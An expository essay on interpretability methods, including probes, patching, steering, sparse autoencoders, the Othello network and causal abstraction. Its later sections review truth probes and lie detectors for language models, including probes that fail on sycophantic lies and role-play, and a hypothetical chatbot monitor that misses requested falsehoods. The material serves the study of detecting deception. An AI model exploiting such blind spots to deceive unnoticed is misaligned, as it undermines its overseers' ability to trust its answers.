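In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) describes a well-known use of patching from 2022. Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", and then restored the original activations in one place at a time. Apart from the last layer, restoring certain activations in a middle layer was the most effective way to bring "Paris"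 back. Changing the weights there could make the model complete the sentence with "Rome", and it also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had only some of the effects that a change of belief would have in a person.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αv

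The direction v often comes from a probe, and α sets the strength of the push, which changes what the network does. Patching and steering both test whether later parts of the network depend on a state. Organism-relative content requires this dependence, but theories based on function also require that training or selection gave the state its role.

Successful steering can still make a state look more important than it is. A probe trained on both hidden units might give each a weight of 0.5. To raise the probe's reading by 4, the researcher could add 4 to each unit. The output would also rise by 4, but the change to the second unit would contribute nothing to that rise.

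### Stitching and sparse autoencoders

Model stitching joins the early layers of one trained network to the late layers of another. The researcher leaves both networks unchanged, trains a simple connecting layer between them, and measures how well the combination performs. If it does nearly as well as the originals, the second network can use the first one's activations after a simple conversion. Stitching therefore tests whether information is in a usable format, but a working network receives it instead of a probe. It can't show that the first network used the information, because the connecting layer could take x from the idle unit.

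Probes, patching and steering all require the researcher to have a property in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a list of candidate features. It is a small additional network that takes an activation vector h, converts it into a much longer list of features f, and reconstructs the vector from them:

f = max(0, Wh + b)

ĥ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make |h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ small. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features, so that most are zero for any given input. Researchers then name each feature based on the inputs that activate it.

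In 2024 Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, the largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only around 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, though the interpretations came from Claude itself. One feature responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model kept talking about the bridge.

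Chalmers also lists several weaknesses. The bridge feature responded to other bridges too, and only slightly more than half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own features. Another feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but a system can flatter people without having a concept of flattery. It is also implausible that every proposition has its own feature, so a list of active concepts does not show how they combine.

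Another problem is that the formula leaves out the network's output. In the two-unit network, h is always (x, x), so one feature is enough to reconstruct both activations. The label "x" would describe that feature correctly, but only an intervention could show that the output depends on just one of the units.

| Method | What it tests | Result for the idle unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Whether an observer can read the property | Reads x perfectly |
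| Control task | Whether the probe could have memorised its answers | Same selectivity as the first unit |
| Activation patching | Whether the output depends on the state | No effect |
| Steering | Whether pushing the state changes the output | No effect |
| Model stitching | Whether another network could use the state | Could supply x to another network |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which features describe the activations compactly | Shares a feature with the first unit |

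The neuron's perspective needs no separate method here, because a researcher can look up every activation and weight that reaches a unit.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding combines probes and interventions into a test for representation. Under this test, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

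Suppose a network that judges grammar wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suspects that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. Harding's criteria suggest three experiments:

1. Train a probe to read parts of speech from the activations. If it succeeds on new sentences, they carry the information.
2. Remove that information from the activations for sentences the network judges correctly, and leave everything else unchanged. If the network uses the information, its judgements should get worse in the expected way.
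3. Change the activations for "waltzes" so that they indicate a noun. If the error came from misrepresentation, the network should now be more inclined to accept the sentence.

Removing information from a network gives stronger evidence that the network uses it if the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a network has to continue "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes both to 50%, that is good evidence that the network uses this information. If the network instead switches to "was", the edit has probably disturbed something else.

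The second experiment is difficult because the edit has to prevent every plausible method from decoding the property. In the two-unit network, a researcher who erased x only from the second unit would see no change and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use x. The edit also has to preserve all other properties, and nobody can train a probe for each of them. Harding therefore treats the criteria as an ideal that experiments can approximate, for example by comparing an edit with random edits of the same size.

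Harding also lets the researcher specify the task, which avoids having to settle how a network's states connect with the world. Errors are then defined relative to that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general. The paper also argues for dropping the third criterion, because misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a failure. But the third experiment can show that correcting one state removes a failure, which neither a probe nor a test of use shows, so the experiment seems worth keeping even if it is not part of the definition.

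### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns to place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to continue lists of moves such as "E3", without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still 0.02% when they removed every game with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, so the network hadn't simply memorised the games.

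They then trained probes to determine from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with more than 25% on an untrained one. The trained network's activations carried information about the board, but apparently not in a form that could be recovered with a weighted sum.

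To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This worked even for positions that no legal game could produce.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. They relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was, and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes for these categories classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75.0% for linear probes for black and white.

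A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If c is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t

A weighted sum of m and t can't reproduce this product, for the same reason that it couldn't detect an edge from two light detectors, but a probe with a hidden layer can. An observer who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours from "mine" and "yours", and vice versa, so the two sets of categories carry the same information in different formats.

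Nanda and colleagues also edited the board by simply adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. In 1,000 test positions, they compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted both missing and illegal moves as errors:

| Change to one square | Average errors without an edit | With the earlier non-linear method | With the linear direction |
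| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

"Black" and "white" are the observer's categories, taken from the rules of the game. Someone who relied only on the first linear probes might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. The edits are good evidence that the network uses the distinction between "mine" and "yours" in its own processing. Some of its attention heads, the parts that pass information from one move to another, also respond only to one player's moves. But "mine" is the researchers' word, and the evidence doesn't support everything it suggests, since the network predicts moves for both sides and doesn't own any discs.

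The network's internal representation of the board only partly explains how it chooses its moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation in 1,000 late positions still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the representation even when it may also have simpler rules.

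Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from these experiments. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses the probes to argue that if representing means carrying information, there is no special obstacle to language models representing the world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives more weight to the edits, which it takes to confirm that the board state plays a causal role. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the training with larger models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the board. These results make it hard to maintain that predicting sequences can never produce a usable model of the states underlying them. Ordinary text is a harder case because nobody has a complete list of the states it describes.

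### Interventions with unlimited maps

An intervention can also mislead if the researcher has too much freedom in describing the network's states. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". An algorithm for this task might find the name that occurs twice and choose the other one.

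To test for this algorithm, researchers choose a map that converts the network's activations into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the repeated name. They run the network on two sentences, swap those coordinates, convert the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, the swap counts as a success.

Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues prove that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. Roughly, if every input produces a different hidden state, and each possible output has a hidden state that produces it, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table. It assigns each state the value the algorithm requires and, when values are swapped, converts them back into a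 state that gives the right output.

In practice, too, their maps achieved 100% success on the names task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. The result resembles Searle's claim that the wall behind him runs a word processor, since here too the translation supplies the structure. The networks needed simpler maps as training progressed, which supports Millhouse's idea of judging a pattern by how short the translation is. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple a map must be. Requiring linear maps rules out the lookup table, but can miss information that a network uses in a non-linear form.

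The proof undermines the claim that a successful swap shows that a network runs one particular algorithm. Setting a unit to zero still shows whether the output depends on it. The Othello edits are more convincing than a swap through an elaborate map, because each adds a fixed direction to the activations.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and the probes were highly accurate on their data. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data included statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but none with "not". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated statements (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*).

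A second method, from 2022, searched without labels for a direction in the activations along which statements and their negations were classified consistently. Levinstein and Herrmann objected that many properties besides truth are roughly consistent in this way, such as being believed by most Westerners. More data can rule out some of these properties, but any set of well-established facts will also be widely accepted and easy to verify.

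Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should have true beliefs about.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rephrasings of the same claims.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can decode it in the same way across different subjects.
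- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the standard of use with an imagined model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifts the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, the state has played the role of a belief. They call uniformity, by contrast, a pragmatic standard, because it makes a state useful to researchers, and a model could track truth piecemeal without meeting it.

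Newer results partly answer the objection about negation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on the simplest statements labelled nearly all true negated statements as false, and vice versa. This would happen if the probes detected that "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together and ignored the "not". In middle layers, probes trained on the simplest statements also worked on negated ones.

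*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth, and on several kinds of lying. Most probes transferred well, but they failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction for truth exists. But directions specific to one domain were better for steering the model, so the direction an observer can read across all domains isn't necessarily the one that most affects the model's output.

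Role-play makes it less clear what a truth probe should detect. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models, some given as ordinary assistants and some in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag false answers given in a role. The probes did especially badly when true and false answers both followed the same role-play instruction, so that the instruction no longer indicated which answers were false.

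To find out what the probes were tracking instead, von Klinski and colleagues built three tests that separate truth from something that usually goes with it:

| What usually goes with truth | How the test separates them |
| --- | --- |
| A likely answer | Earlier examples reward false answers, which makes another false answer more likely |
| Agreement with the character's belief | The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 |
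| Following instructions | Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the true answer is "(13)" and the false one "[11]" |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on data that included answers conflicting with instructions, passed all three and did best overall. Linear probes can evidently track truth much more closely than the earlier ones did, although the new probe could still be tracking some other property that nobody has thought to test for.

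The study defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions that the assistant got wrong. This ensures that the model can give the true answer, but the study therefore can't show how the probes respond to false beliefs. If a probe indicates that a model believes Sydney is Australia's capital, either the model has a false belief or the probe is wrong. Evidence that the model uses this information could help to decide, for example if it also sends people to Sydney to visit the national parliament.

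### Does the philosophical dispute matter?

One answer is that prediction and control are enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) infers a degree of belief from a model's outputs alone and tests whether this single number helps predict the model's answers to new prompts. It finds that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful. Much like Dennett's intentional stance, this approach doesn't require finding an internal state that represents what the model believes. An engineer could likewise say that editing the Othello board works, and that it doesn't matter whether philosophers call the result "content".

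But a probe's predictions can fail when conditions change. Suppose a company monitors its chatbot with a probe meant to detect truth, but the probe actually tracks whether the chatbot follows instructions. The probe will seem to work as long as users ask for accurate answers. When a user asks for a convincing falsehood and the chatbot complies, the probe will classify the answer as true. The engineer can reply that this is a bad prediction and that better training data would fix it. The new probe from von Klinski and colleagues supports that reply.

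But building such data requires deciding what counts as a lie. Suppose a model playing a flat-earther gives 100 false answers, and a probe that follows the character's beliefs flags none of them. The probe has missed 100 lies if a lie is a statement that contradicts the assistant's default belief, but none if a lie is a statement that contradicts the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues choose the first definition for safety, since users see the same falsehood either way. That is a sensible reason to flag the answers, but it doesn't show that the model was deceiving anyone, because playing a character who says false things isn't deception, as with an actor on stage.

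The distinction between information that is present in a network and information that the network uses also matters in practice. Suppose an employer wants to be sure that a network doesn't use gender when it recommends applicants. A probe finds information about gender in one group of units, and the employer erases it there. If those units didn't affect the recommendations, the erasure changes nothing, and the network may still use information about gender from other units. Fairness depends on what the network uses, so the employer needs to intervene on the network and compare its recommendations as well as probe it.

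Chalmers also wants more than decodable concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" could be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". It also matters whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has the goal of starting one. He therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which explains an AI system through attitudes such as belief and desire towards whole propositions. The long-term aim is a "thought log" that might record that a chess program has the goal of winning and gives a certain move an 80% chance of achieving it.

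No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Probes need examples for which researchers already know the truth, and it isn't obvious how to extend them from beliefs to goals. Many models write out their reasoning as propositions, but this text can leave out or misstate what led to an answer. Some researchers have begun to combine concepts into propositions. In 2024 Feng and colleagues recovered facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" by using separate probes for names and countries and a third that detected which name belonged with which country.

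Chalmers accepts that the algorithm alone might predict everything a system does, often better than beliefs and goals would. But that explanation could be too complicated for people to follow, would miss generalisations, and wouldn't explain why the system acted as it did. These are good reasons to describe systems in terms of beliefs and desires, though Egan could accept them and still treat the contents as a gloss. Chalmers also avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by allowing "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have.

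Parts of the philosophical dispute make no difference to an engineer. A realist and a deflationist about content would run the same tests on a lie detector, and a network whose random weights happened to match a trained model's would be just as dangerous. The choice of concept matters more when someone claims that a model lied. A probe may justify a warning that an answer is false, but calling the answer a lie also requires evidence that the model believed otherwise, and a reason to attribute that belief to the model rather than to one of the characters it can play.
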